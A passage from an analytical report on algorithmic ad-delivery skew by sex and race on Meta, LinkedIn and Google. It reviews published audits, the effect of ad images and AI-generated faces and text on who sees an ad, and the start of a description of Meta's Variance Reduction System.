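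Those ads offered cheap and luxury homes to rent and to buy, and ran beside a plain ad that linked to Google. White users made up an estimated 27 per cent of the viewers of the luxury rental ads and 49 per cent of the viewers of the ads for cheap houses to buy. The plain ad reached about the same mix as the luxury rentals. The ads for cheap houses had the audience closest to an even split, but compared with the plain ad, they were the ones Facebook had steered towards white users. The audiences for the housing ads differed little by sex.

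Ali and colleagues spent just over $8,500 on the whole study. Their lumber ads went mostly to white men, but they did not claim that all lumber ads would.

### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a single Facebook ad offering "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and maths) in 191 countries, targeting all adults. Over 20 per cent more men than women saw it, and the gap was widest among people in their prime working years.

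A lack of interest among women did not seem to cause the gap, since the women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than the men did. Facebook did not have fewer women than men. The gap also did not follow national figures on women's education, employment or general inequality, as it might have if the software had picked up local attitudes.

Price was a better explanation. In data that Lambrecht and Tucker collected separately, women cost more to reach than men on average worldwide, especially in the age group where the ad had missed the most women. In sales data from an online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to buy something, which would give shops good reason to outbid a careers website for them. When Lambrecht and Tucker ran a similar campaign on three other platforms, men received more impressions than women on all three.

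The argument from clicks is weaker than it looks, because Facebook chose which women saw the ad and may have picked only the keenest.

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation more directly. They ran the same ad to the same target audience on daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, several times each. Men made up more than 55 per cent of the people who saw it on the smallest budgets and less than 45 per cent on the largest. Budget and the share of men were more strongly correlated when the ad could go to any adult in the United States (−0.88) than when it could go only to a list the researchers had uploaded (−0.73). They suggest that a larger pool gives the delivery system more freedom to choose. If so, rules that force advertisers to widen their audiences, as the Special Ad Category does, also increase the effect that the price of reaching each group has on who sees the ad.

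Lambrecht and Tucker tried to even out delivery of their job ad by running separate campaigns for men and women. The platform rejected the campaigns because aiming job ads at one sex breaks federal law.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications, 2021

Imana and colleagues ran their job ads in February 2021, more than a year after Facebook's limits on targeting took effect. They declared the ads as job ads and aimed them at an audience with about as many men as women. Their audit is therefore the best outside test of whether the limits produced even delivery before Meta began correcting delivery itself.

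The Domino's and Instacart drivers were one of three pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different shares of women:

| Job | Employer or trade with fewer women | Employer or trade with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, 2% of drivers | Instacart, more than 50% |
| Software engineer | Nvidia, perhaps 14% of technical staff | Netflix, 35% |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive; 17.9% in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers; 62% in jewellery shops |

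The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report and the jobs were in North Carolina, but the auditors needed the figure only to choose a pair of ads. The ads had neutral text and showed logos or offices instead of people, and the auditors ran each pair three times on each platform.

On Facebook, all nine runs showed significant skew, always in the direction of the existing workforce. In the sales ads, the z-statistic was 11 or more. Imana and colleagues counted impressions, which makes z too high when one person sees an ad several times. But even if every viewer had seen the ad four times, a z of 11 would fall only to 5.5, still well above the threshold for significance.

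On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant skew, and the ninth leaned slightly the opposite way from what the auditors expected. However, the audit was too small to rule out a gap of five percentage points. LinkedIn hides the location of very small groups of viewers, so the auditors could not infer the sex behind 31 to 44 per cent of the impressions in the runs they broke down. In one of those runs, women made up 54 per cent of the identifiable impressions for the Instacart ad and 49 per cent for the Domino's ad. With about 450 such impressions per ad, that gap gives a z-score of only 1.6, whereas with 2,000 per ad it would give about 3.4. LinkedIn's delivery may well have been even, since women made up about 53 per cent for both the Netflix and Nvidia ads. Facebook's gaps in the same tests were far larger.

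The auditors had set the ads to reach people likely to act on them, as most employers would. They then reran the Facebook ads to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine runs still showed significant skew. An employer who switched goals could reduce the skew but not eliminate it, and Facebook could not attribute the remaining gap to an advertiser's request for clicks.

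### College ads, 2023 to 2024

Meta's Special Ad Categories do not cover college ads, so Meta does not limit their targeting in the same way or apply its VRS correction to them. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested these ads between April 2023 and April 2024. They paired for-profit colleges, which enrol a larger share of Black students, with public universities that also taught online and admitted about half of applicants or more. For example, 79 per cent of students at Strayer University were Black, compared with 7 per cent at Colorado State University.

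The ads had matching text and showed a campus or a logo. Each ran to 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters, then again with the areas swapped, and reached at least 1,500 people each time. The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six runs:

| Pair | Gap in Black users' share, two runs | z, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 and 7 points | 4.06 and 4.58 |
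| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 points | 2.07 and 1.32 |
| Monroe College and Arizona State | 4 and 5 points | 2.67 and 3.05 |

The auditors tested only for skew in the direction they had predicted, which lowers the significance threshold to 1.64. Five of the six runs were significant by that test. The gaps widened when the auditors used pictures like those in the colleges' real ads.

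The researchers also advertised three for-profit colleges from a federal list of institutions that had faced lawsuits or fines over deceptive marketing. Meta showed DeVry University's ad to an audience that was 52 per cent Black, compared with 44 per cent for Colorado State's ad. The gap was statistically significant for two of the three for-profit colleges. Unlike with job ads, where the group that sees fewer ads loses out, the group that sees more of these ads may be worse off if the college is poor value.

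The college ads are less closely matched than the job ads. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that family ties to a college, or familiarity with its name, might differ by race and affect how relevant the ad is. They tried to limit this by avoiding elite colleges and by advertising to random voters in a state with no link to any of the colleges. Meta's software could still have correctly predicted more interest among Black users if they had heard of Strayer more often.

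### Prediction, competition and engagement

Corpus and Koenecke list three main causes of skew: the platform's predictions of relevance, competition from other advertisers, and real differences in how often groups respond. The software's predictions of how people will respond can differ between men and women because the predictions are wrong or because men and women do respond differently.

Ali and colleagues' budget test varied only the budget, so it isolates the effect of competition. Lambrecht and Tucker also support the competition explanation, using ad prices, but they had no second ad to compare and could not see rivals' bids. The paired ads for jobs and colleges isolate the effect of what an ad offers and shows, which has to work through the platform's own scoring. In Ali and colleagues' tests, this effect was much larger than the effect of competition. Changing the budget moved men's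 share of the audience by about ten points, while changing the job moved it by about 75, from 90 per cent for lumber jobs to 15 per cent for supermarket cashier jobs.

No audit so far has isolated real differences in how groups respond to ads. Comparing ads for jobs that require the same qualifications does not isolate them, and only the platform can show an ad to a random sample of its audience.

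Pairing also controls for competition less completely than the auditors say. Imana and colleagues write that market forces affect both ads in a pair equally, but the same prices can affect the two ads differently. In the Columbus auction, the best rival total is 0.22 for a man and 0.27 for a woman. An ad with a total of 0.25 for everyone reaches only men, and an ad with a total of 0.29 for everyone reaches both sexes. An auditor would find a large gap between the two ads, although the software predicted no difference between men and women for either.

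Competition from other advertisers can't explain why one ad goes 85 per cent to women while another goes 90 per cent to men. It could explain some of the gaps of two to seven points in the college audit, if other advertisers paid more to reach one racial group and the for-profit colleges' ads were generally stronger or weaker than the public colleges' ads. Running each ad at several budgets, as Ali and colleagues did with their test ad, would show how much of a small gap was due to price.

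### A tool that ignored sex, age and postcode

The closest test of a feature restriction itself is a study of Special Ad Audience, the modified version of Lookalike Audience that the 2019 settlement required. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) fed the same lists of people to both tools and compared the resulting audiences.

To test for skew by sex, the researchers took lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records, varied the share of men, and showed an ad for Google's search page to the audiences each tool built from them. With a list of only women, 96.1 per cent of the viewers were women under the ordinary tool and 91.2 per cent under the restricted one. Removing sex from the inputs more than doubled the share of men, but the audience was still overwhelmingly female. The Justice Department later cited the figures from the matching test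 with a list of men. With either tool, a list of people aged 18 to 24 produced viewers with an average age of about 22.

To measure race, the researchers used a different method. They uploaded lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters from North Carolina, then compared Facebook's estimates of an audience's size with and without the people on each list. In one example, Facebook estimated that a Lookalike audience had 397,000 people, or 360,000 with the white voters excluded. The difference of 37,000 was about 46 per cent of the 81,000 people on the white list whom Facebook could reach, so nearly half of them must have been in the audience. The next table shows the same measure for audiences built from 10,000 voters of one race or party.

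| Source list | Tool | Overlap with own group | Overlap with other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad Audience | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 42.0% | 16.9% |
| White voters | Special Ad Audience | 35.8% | 10.4% |
| Democrats | Lookalike | 51.6% | 31.8% |
| Democrats | Special Ad Audience | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Republicans | Lookalike | 50.0% | 28.1% |
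| Republicans | Special Ad Audience | 47.0% | 25.0% |

In this comparison, the restricted tool's audiences were no less skewed by race than the ordinary tool's. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 new lists of each race, the restricted tool's audiences were slightly less skewed, but the racial gap remained. They call the racial result suggestive rather than conclusive because they knew the race of only the minority of each audience who appeared in the voter file.

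They also simulated an employer that wants more people like its current staff and has no intent to discriminate. They generated every possible email address with two to five letters before "@fb.com", and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users, presumably its own employees. When they aimed a job ad at the Special Ad Audience built from that list, 88 per cent of the people it reached were men, compared with 54 per cent for the same ad when they built the audience from random phone numbers.

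Sapiezynski and colleagues attribute the skew to the remaining data, which can stand in for what Facebook removed. They did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly. These proxies need not be strong. Suppose 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women like a certain page. Guessing a user's sex from that page alone is right 60 per cent of the time. With 25 such pages, independent of one another, going by the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time, and with 101 pages about 98 per cent. Real signals overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but large systems can use hundreds or thousands of them. The tool did not have to guess anyone's sex, because it looked for people who resembled those on the list, and a list of men differs from other users largely in the things men do more often than women.

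This audit does not show what happens to an ad aimed at everyone, because an employer who uploads a list of men has not targeted neutrally. It shows how little may change when a platform hides protected traits from its software but still lets the software use behaviour correlated with them. Meta has since removed traits such as age and sex from the models that deliver regulated ads in the United States and Canada, and none of the audits described here tests that change on its own. Judging by the results for Special Ad Audience, the change probably narrows the gaps a little.

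### When auditors have to guess race

Only a few American states publish voter files that record race, so auditors elsewhere have to estimate it. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) worked out how this affects an audit. They applied the surname-and-address method, which Meta also uses, to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on file, and labelled a voter Black or white when the estimated probability was above 50 per cent. Of the voters labelled Black, 47 per cent were white, and of those labelled white, 14 per cent were Black.

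They proved that, under their assumptions, such errors in identifying race never create skew where there is none but always make real skew look smaller. In one of their examples, 8.7 per cent of the Black people and 11.3 per cent of the white people in an audience see one ad, while 10 per cent of each group see the other. If the auditors know everyone's race, they find that Black people make up 43.5 per cent of the first ad's viewers and 50 per cent of the second's, a gap of 6.5 points. With the error rates above, and leaving aside the few people of other races, each group labelled Black or white includes people of the other race, and the gap shrinks to about 2.4 points. With 2,000 viewers per ad, z drops from about 4.1 to 1.5, and the auditors report finding no skew.

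Imana and colleagues propose a correction that uses the known error rates to estimate the true numbers. In simulations it detected skew that the uncorrected test missed, but they have not tried it on real ads. Requiring a probability of 70 per cent instead of 50 before labelling a voter's race also helps, although 38 per cent of the voters labelled Black would still be white. The audit would also have to leave out many people whose names are weak evidence of their race.

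The proof assumes that the platform's skew follows people's true race. But delivery software responds to behaviour, which may have more to do with where a person lives than with their race, and the surname method also uses addresses. If the software treats white residents of a mostly Black neighbourhood much as it treats their neighbours, the method's errors would hide less of the skew than the theorem implies.

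This kind of error does not affect the main audits of job, housing and college ads, because they used voters' recorded race or sex. It matters for anyone who wants to repeat those audits in Ohio.

### What the audits leave open

These auditors saw only who received an ad, so they cannot establish intent without evidence from inside the company. A model that learned from clicks could deliver the same ad to the same people as a model built to exclude women.

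None of these studies tracked whether viewers applied, got a job or signed a lease. A firm that also recruits through a union hall or a jobs website might hire the same people however Facebook delivers its ads. Uneven delivery is likely to have a greater effect when a small employer advertises nowhere else. Such an employer is also likely to have a small budget, which in Ali and colleagues' test meant a smaller share of women in the audience.

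The auditors bought small amounts of advertising, typically $20 a day or $50 per ad. They compared delivery to men and women, or to Black and white users, and had no good way to measure disability, religion or family status. Most used voters from one state, but according to Imana and colleagues, the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch reproduced the 2019 Facebook findings with European users in 2020.

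The audit percentages from 2019 and 2021 also predate a change to Meta's ad system. Meta began applying VRS to housing ads in January 2023 and to job and credit ads later that year.

| Platform and ads | Newest outside test | When the ads ran | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook job ads, before VRS | Imana and colleagues, 2021 | February 2021 | By sex, in all nine runs |
| Facebook housing ads, before VRS | The government's two-town test | By June 2022 | By race |
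| Meta college ads, without VRS | Imana and colleagues, 2024 | April 2023 to April 2024 | By race, in five of six runs with neutral ads |
| Meta ads with VRS | Imana and colleagues, 2025 | By June 2025 | Smaller with VRS than without |
| Google Search, state business-support ads | Corpus and Koenecke | April to November 2024 | Towards users Google labelled male |
| LinkedIn job ads | Imana and colleagues, 2021 | February 2021 | None in eight of nine runs |

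The Google study came out in June 2026 but measured uneven delivery from a year and a half earlier. The LinkedIn evidence is nearly six years old. All the table's results for Meta's regulated ads predate 27 June 2026, when the settlement that required VRS was due to end.

Repeating the 2021 test would not cost much. Imana and colleagues spent close to $5,000 in total on Facebook and LinkedIn ads, although the work took several months. Running ads for the same pairs of employers again now, declared as job ads, would show whether Meta's delivery has stayed closer to even since the settlement's term ran out.

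## Does the content of an ad change who sees it?

When Ali and colleagues changed the job in their 2019 ads, men's share of the viewers moved by about 75 percentage points. But the headline, text, link and pictures also changed with the job, and AI tools can make only some of these. Withholding an AI image tool can make delivery fairer only if the picture affects who sees the ad. In that case, advertisers could use the tool for rough targeting, and withholding it would close a way around the targeting limits.

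### Swapping one part at a time

Ali and colleagues tested the parts of an ad separately, using one ad for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. Both ads targeted American adults of either sex and had the same budget. In the simplest version, each ad contained only a link and a blank white picture. Men made up 48 per cent of viewers for the bodybuilding ad and 40 per cent for the cosmetics ad. Adding the headline and text changed little. Once the researchers added the pictures, men made up more than 75 per cent of viewers for the bodybuilding ad and less than 10 per cent for the cosmetics ad.

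The researchers then swapped the pictures. The cosmetics picture with bodybuilding text still went mostly to women, while the bodybuilding picture with cosmetics text went to men and women almost equally, so the words had some influence. In another test, they ran the original ads for six and a half hours before swapping the pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing each ad had reversed, although neither sex's likelihood of clicking had changed noticeably.

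The speed of the change suggested that Facebook's software was analysing the pictures itself rather than relying on data about who clicked. To test this, the researchers chose five pictures that they expected to interest men and five that they expected to interest women, and made a 98 per cent transparent copy of each. The copies looked like white squares on Facebook, but the files still contained the pictures. The text, link and budget were the same for every ad.

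Among all American adults, the pictures meant for men reached an audience that was about 58 per cent male, and the pictures meant for women reached one about 44 per cent male. The gap was about the same with invisible copies of the pictures, which all looked like white squares to viewers, so viewers' reactions cannot explain it. An employer's picture can therefore start to affect who sees a job ad before anyone has seen it.

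These pictures showed different subjects, and the software can use a picture of make-up to roughly identify what an ad is selling. An employer advertising a driving job has fewer options, mainly whether to show a person and which one. Ali and colleagues used photographs of Black and white men and women in their job ads, but their results did not settle whether the person pictured affected who saw the ad.

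### Faces that differ only in race, sex or age

*Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of how the person pictured in an ad affects who sees it. The researchers bought 100 stock photographs of people, five for each combination of two races, two sexes and five ages from child to elderly, and put each one in the same ad for a career guide. They targeted the ads at a balanced list of voters in Florida and North Carolina, which let them infer viewers' race from the state.

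Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and background, so the researchers repeated the test with synthetic faces. They generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN 2, an image model, and identified which of its internal values were associated with age, sex and race. They then changed only those values to turn five starting faces into 100 versions. However, changing a man's face into a woman's also tended to broaden the smile.

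The table gives the change in the audience, in percentage points, when only the face changes.

| Ads | Black face instead of white: Black share of viewers | Woman's face instead of man's: women's share | Child's face instead of adult's: women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock photos, viewers of all ages | +18.1 | −2.6 (could be chance) | +9.2 |
| Stock photos, younger viewers | +25.3 | +7.8 | +13.3 |
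| Synthetic faces, younger viewers | +23.4 | +13.8 | +16.4 |
| Synthetic faces in job ads | +10.5 | +0.2 (could be chance) | Not tested |

An elderly face also raised the share of viewers aged 65 and over by about 12 percentage points. But Facebook did not always show ads to people who resembled the person pictured. It showed the stock photographs of teenage girls to an audience that was 57 per cent male, and men over 55 saw far more ads picturing young women than ads picturing young men.

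The last row of the table matters most for the regulated categories. Kaplan and colleagues advertised the same eleven jobs as Ali and colleagues, using synthetic adult faces over stock backgrounds, and declared the ads as job ads. A Black woman's face raised the Black share of viewers by 14.1 percentage points compared with a white woman's, and a Black man's face by 7.0 points compared with a white man's. For the lumber job, the audience was 55 per cent Black when the ad showed a Black man and 28 per cent Black when it showed a white man.

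The sex of the face in the job ads made no clear difference to who saw them. Showing a woman's face instead of a man's raised women's share of the audience by 2.3 points when the face was Black and lowered it by 2.0 points when it was white, and either change could be due to chance. The test was small, with 88 ads costing $217 in total, so it could have missed an effect of two or three points, but not one close to the 75-point gap between the lumber and supermarket ads in 2019.

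On this evidence, advertisers could use an image generator to target ads by race to a modest degree, but hardly at all by sex. The generator need not be Meta's own, since Kaplan and colleagues made the faces in their Facebook ads with outside software.

Kaplan and colleagues overstate the case when they refer on the project's website to the "futility" of removing sensitive targeting features. A landlord with the old exclusion menu could keep every member of a group from seeing an ad, whereas changing the face in an ad moved the audience by 10 to 25 points. An employer hoping to recruit more Black workers can also choose the face in its ad to reach them, since it is not allowed to target them directly.

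### The pictures employers choose

Employers were already choosing pictures along these lines without AI. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (Nagaraj Rao and Korolova, 2023) examined job ads for truck drivers and nurses, collected from Facebook's public ad library in January 2023. Of the 159 truck advertisers that showed drivers, 57 per cent showed only men. Of the 259 nursing advertisers that showed nurses, 42 per cent showed only women. The paper concludes that using pictures of only one group is "almost analogous to explicitly targeting that demographic".

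The comparison with targeting is weak for sex. About 92 per cent of American truck drivers are men, so an employer that photographed one driver at random would show a man about 92 per cent of the time. Of the 33 truck advertisers whose single picture showed a driver, 25, or 76 per cent, showed only men. The advertisers with the most pictures also showed a more balanced mix than the actual workforce. Men appeared in 83 per cent of their truck pictures with people, and women appeared in 71 per cent of their nursing pictures, while 88 per cent of American nurses are women.

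The ad library does not report who saw a job ad, so Nagaraj Rao and Korolova could not measure delivery. Pictures of men probably did not keep the truck ads from reaching women, judging by the job ads that Kaplan and colleagues ran eight months earlier.

Such pictures may still discourage women who do see the ads. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova cite research finding that pictures on recruitment sites influence who applies. They also cite American housing cases that treat ads with only white models as a message to Black readers. Even perfectly balanced ad delivery would not remove this harm.

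Their argument is stronger for race, where the face does change delivery, but their example overstates it. In the example, a lumber company runs 100 ads, 51 with white men and 49 with Black men, and Facebook amplifies this small imbalance into a skewed audience. On the lumber figures from Kaplan and colleagues, about 59 per cent of the viewers would be white. With 50 ads of each kind the figure would still be 58.5 per cent, so the extra ad with a white man adds only about a quarter of a point. Most of the skew arises because the white man's picture shifted the audience towards white viewers more than the Black man's shifted it towards Black viewers.

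Employers can also rebalance their pictures without an AI image generator. In 2021, women made up 28 per cent of the people pictured in technician ads from Monster, a jobs website. In 2022 they made up 67 per cent, after Monster switched to pictures of mixed groups for most of its jobs.

### What AI tools draw and write

A generator affects delivery only if its pictures differ from those the advertiser would otherwise use. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, asked eight openly available image models for portraits of a person, specifying either no emotion or one of six. Very few of the 56,000 faces looked old. In six of the models, more than 80 per cent looked 20 to 39. Most of the models also overrepresented white faces relative to the world's population. Young Black women made up 1.3 per cent of the faces on average, a quarter of the share an unbiased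 generator would produce.

When prompts asked for sad or frightened people, more of the faces drawn were white, middle-aged and male. A lender that asked for a worried face to advertise debt relief would therefore be more likely to get a middle-aged white man, even without mentioning age, race or sex.

The world's population is a poor benchmark for an American advertiser, who would otherwise run an ordinary ad. In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025) gave the messages of real ads to three image models and used software to classify the people in the resulting images. They also had the language model Llama 3 expand each message into a detailed description for AuraFlow, one of the image models, to draw.

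| Source of the ads | Men | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ads | 64% | 73% | 13% |
| Flux | 59% | 56% | 10% |
| DALL-E 3 | 75% | 60% | 2% |
| AuraFlow | 84% | 70% | 8% |
| AuraFlow, with Llama 3 descriptions | 62% | 43% | 18% |

The generated ads showed a smaller share of white people than the real ones, but not reliably more Black people. DALL-E 3's images showed many more Asian and Middle Eastern people and hardly any Black people. In some cases, rewording the prompt changed AuraFlow's results more than switching to a different model would have, so an advertiser's results would depend heavily on how the platform's tool phrases its prompts. The tools that Meta and Google offer advertisers were not tested and may have different defaults.

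Image models can produce more stereotyped images when the prompt names a job. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova cite a 2023 study by Luccioni and colleagues in which models almost always showed care workers such as dental assistants as women and chief executives as men.

AI-written text also varies with its intended audience. For *Towards Equitable AI* (2025), Yilmaz and Ashqar had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for a savings product, aimed at people of different sexes, ages, incomes and education levels. One slogan for men read "Savings made easy, man-style!", while one for women began "Savings made beautiful." The slogans for women, young people, people on low incomes and people with less education differed most from those written for a general audience. Yilmaz and Ashqar measured these differences by counting words on fixed lists, a crude test of what a slogan promises.

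Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, also found that three language models wrote more assertive messages about climate and energy for men and young people, and warmer, more hedged ones for women and older people. The gaps widened when the prompt included a theme and a region, as a real campaign's prompt would.

In both studies, the researchers told the model whom to write for. A lender that must target all adults can still ask a chatbot for a slogan aimed at women. But in Ali and colleagues' test, an ad's text alone barely affected delivery, so in 2019 such slogans would have changed what people read more than who saw it. Text affects delivery more if the software that chooses the viewers can interpret it.

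### Language models that judge relevance

Platforms increasingly use language models to judge how well an ad matches what someone is looking for, which makes the model part of ad delivery rather than a tool for the advertiser. In October 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft published a test of this use, *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and Qwen-7B, a smaller model they had trained on 700,000 labelled examples of searches and ads.

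They wrote searches such as "jobs for female" and "jobs for male" and paired each with the same real ad. The trained model then estimated the probability that the ad was relevant:

| Ad | Search for "females" | Search for "women" | Search for "males" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering jobs | 0.270 | 0.369 | 0.867 |
| Nursing jobs | 0.871 | 0.862 | 0.246 |

Microsoft shifted the published scores by undisclosed amounts to protect company information, so the gaps between scores are more informative than the scores themselves. The two words for women gave similar results, so an odd word choice is unlikely to explain the pattern. GPT-4o, which labelled each pair good, fair or bad, showed the same pattern for engineering and nursing. But it rated loan ads higher for men, while the trained model rated them slightly higher for women.

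The trained model gave an ad for luxury houses a score of 0.625 when the search mentioned white people and 0.538 when it mentioned Black people. An ad for low-cost houses scored 0.611 for white people and 0.819 for Black people. If a platform used these scores to choose between the two ads, it would show the luxury houses to white house hunters and the low-cost houses to Black house hunters. But GPT-4o rated both ads higher for Black people than for white people, so the direction of the racial gap for the luxury ad depended on the model.

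The age results were too erratic to interpret. An engineering ad scored 0.373 for "young adults" and 0.893 for "people aged 22 to 35", though these groups largely overlap. The trained model also scored the same searches and ads lower in Chinese (54.4 per cent) than in English (66.7 per cent), which could disadvantage employers and job seekers who use Chinese. GPT-4o, however, was slightly more lenient in Chinese.

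Wang and colleagues did not measure who saw any ads, and they chose the GPT-4o comparisons because the differences were large. They also point out that people rarely state their sex or race in a search. The associations would have more effect if a platform had the model judge relevance using a description of the user, because the description might reveal those traits. This is a guess about how platforms might use such models, and the researchers did not test it.

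Withholding a text or image tool from an employer does not stop the relevance model from producing these scores. Even if the Columbus firm wrote its ad by hand and used no picture, the model would still apply any associations it had learned between women and driving jobs.

### Many versions of one ad

The experiments so far gave each ad one picture or one text, but Meta's software can also choose among several versions of an ad. Together with the findings on pictures, this suggests that an ad system could sort people into groups that nobody chose. This is an inference from separate findings, not a measured result.

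Suppose a lender targets all adults and writes one line about its loans. The text tool turns the line into two versions, one about small loans with quick decisions and the other about borrowing up to $100,000. As in the Columbus example, Meta bids $10 per click, the quality score is 0.05, and the best rival total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30. The click rates are invented:

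| Version | Men's click rate | Total for men | Women's click rate | Total for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 0.016 | 0.21 | 0.020 | 0.25 |
| Up to $100,000 | 0.020 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.21 |

Meta enters the stronger version for each person, so the men who see the lender's ad all see the large loan and the women all see the small one. The lender wins 75 per cent of its chances to reach each sex, so its viewers are half men and half women, and an auditor who checked only the campaign's total audience would find no skew. If the lender had run only the large-loan version, it would have won 75 per cent of its chances to reach men and 55 per cent for women. Its audience would have been 58 per cent men, but many women would have learned about the large loan.

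The lender never asked for this split and might never notice it. No one at Meta would need to intend it either, since the software only picks the version with the highest predicted value. In practice, click rates vary from person to person, so the split would be less complete. It could begin with the first impression, because in 2019 Facebook's software was already classifying pictures before anyone clicked.

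Sorting viewers between versions of an ad does little harm when every version offers the same thing. If men see a van and women see a woman at the wheel, both learn about the driving job. Sorting does more harm when the versions stress different loans or different homes, as in the government's experiment with two neighbouring towns. The risk is therefore greater with a tool that rewrites an offer than with one that changes a picture's background.

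Who benefits from having many versions of an ad also depends on which people the image generator depicts. At the average rate that Wei and colleagues found, a set of 20 portraits has about a 23 per cent chance of including a young Black woman, compared with about 66 per cent for an unbiased generator. If pictures of Black people help an ad reach Black viewers, as they did in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, most sets generated at the lower rate would lack the version most likely to reach young Black women.

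Software that ranks draft ads before they run could narrow the choice further. Aghazadeh and Kovashka made pictures that were identical except for the race of the person, covering six groups, and asked AI models that can read images which was more persuasive. If a model had no preference, each group would appear in about 17 per cent of the pictures it chose. White people appeared in 27 per cent of the pictures GPT-4o chose, 22 per cent of those QwenVL chose and 18 per cent of those InternVL chose. Models that read only a description of each picture did not favour white people.

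An auditor could test for sorting by running the same declared job ad with automatic versions on and off, and counting the men and women who saw each version. Meta would need to report the audience for each version separately.

### How much a restriction could remove

Restricting generative tools cannot change what an ad is for. The job ads that Imana and colleagues ran in 2021 had no generated pictures and showed no people, but Facebook still skewed their delivery by sex. Withholding an image generator would not have prevented that skew.

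Changing the race of the person pictured in a job ad would shift the Black share of its viewers by at most about 10.5 percentage points. An AI image generator would have that effect only if it always drew white people and the advertiser would otherwise have shown only Black people. In the 2019 audit, the Black share of viewers differed by 47 points between the lumber ads and the taxi ads. Even if the generator had its largest possible effect, restricting it would remove less than a quarter of a gap that size.

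The likely effect of withholding an AI ad tool is much smaller. Black people made up 13 per cent of the people in the real ads that Aghazadeh and Kovashka studied, and between 2 per cent (DALL-E 3) and 18 per cent (AuraFlow with Llama 3's descriptions) in the generated ones. Multiplying the difference by 10.5 points gives a rough estimate of the effect. Withholding a tool that behaved like DALL-E 3 would raise the Black share of a job ad's viewers by about 1.2 points, while withholding one that behaved like AuraFlow with Llama 3's descriptions would lower it by about half a point. These estimates assume that employers would otherwise use pictures like those in real ads, and that faces of other races affect delivery as white faces do.

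Changing the face in a job ad had no measurable effect on the sex of the people who saw it, so the estimate is close to zero. Other pictures could matter more. The stereotyped pictures in the transparency test moved men's share of the audience by about 14 points among all American adults, about a fifth of the 75-point range between jobs. The bodybuilding and cosmetics pictures moved it much further, but a lumber company is unlikely to use a picture of cosmetics in its job ad, and it wouldn't need AI to do so.

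These estimates cover ads with a single picture, so they leave out any sorting of viewers among many versions of an ad. They also rely on tests that ran before Meta began correcting the delivery of job ads in 2023, and that correction may have weakened the effect of the face. An auditor would struggle to detect a change this small, because telling a one-point gap between two ads from chance takes about 19,000 viewers per ad, and the ads in the college audit reached as few as 1,500.

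## Can a platform correct uneven delivery, and at what cost?

Withholding an image generator would change the Black share of a job ad's viewers by about one percentage point. Meta can change it much more by adjusting its own bids. In the main outside test, its Variance Reduction System (VRS) brought the racial mix of every ad labelled as housing to within ten percentage points of the estimated baseline, but those ads reached about a tenth fewer people for the same money.

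### Measuring the gap

VRS compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible ratio is its share of the baseline, and its delivery ratio is its share of the ad's impressions:

**eligible ratio = ads seen in the past 30 days by the group's members in the eligible audience ÷ ads seen by the whole eligible audience**

**delivery ratio = the ad's impressions shown to the group ÷ all the ad's impressions**

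The variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the baseline and its share of impressions, ignoring minus signs. If men and women each make up half of the baseline, and an ad's impressions go 40 per cent to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 per cent. One impression in ten would have to move from women to men to match the baseline.

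For race, Meta uses four groups: white, Hispanic, Black and everyone else. These figures are invented:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hispanic | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Black | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Other | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The differences add up to 0.16, so the variance is 0.08, or 8 per cent. The ad meets the settlement's main limit of 10 per cent, even though nobody in the last group, which includes Asian Americans, has seen it. An ad can meet this limit without reaching anyone in a group that makes up less than 10 per cent of the eligible audience.

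Accounts of the baseline also conflict. Imana and colleagues write that it counts ads of every kind that a person has seen, but Guidehouse wrote in its first report on Meta's figures, in June 2023, that the weights count only housing ads. If Guidehouse is right, Ebadolahi's objection that the baseline depends on past delivery is much stronger than it first appears, because a woman to whom Meta had shown no housing ads in the past month would have no weight when Meta worked out who should see the next one.

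### Changing the bids

Timmaraju and colleagues, the Meta engineers who built the system, describe how it corrects an ad while it is running:

1. Meta counts the ad's impressions in batches and totals them by sex and estimated race. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode.
2. It adds random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can use them to work out one person's race.
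3. It compares the totals with the baseline and notes which groups are seeing too little of the ad.
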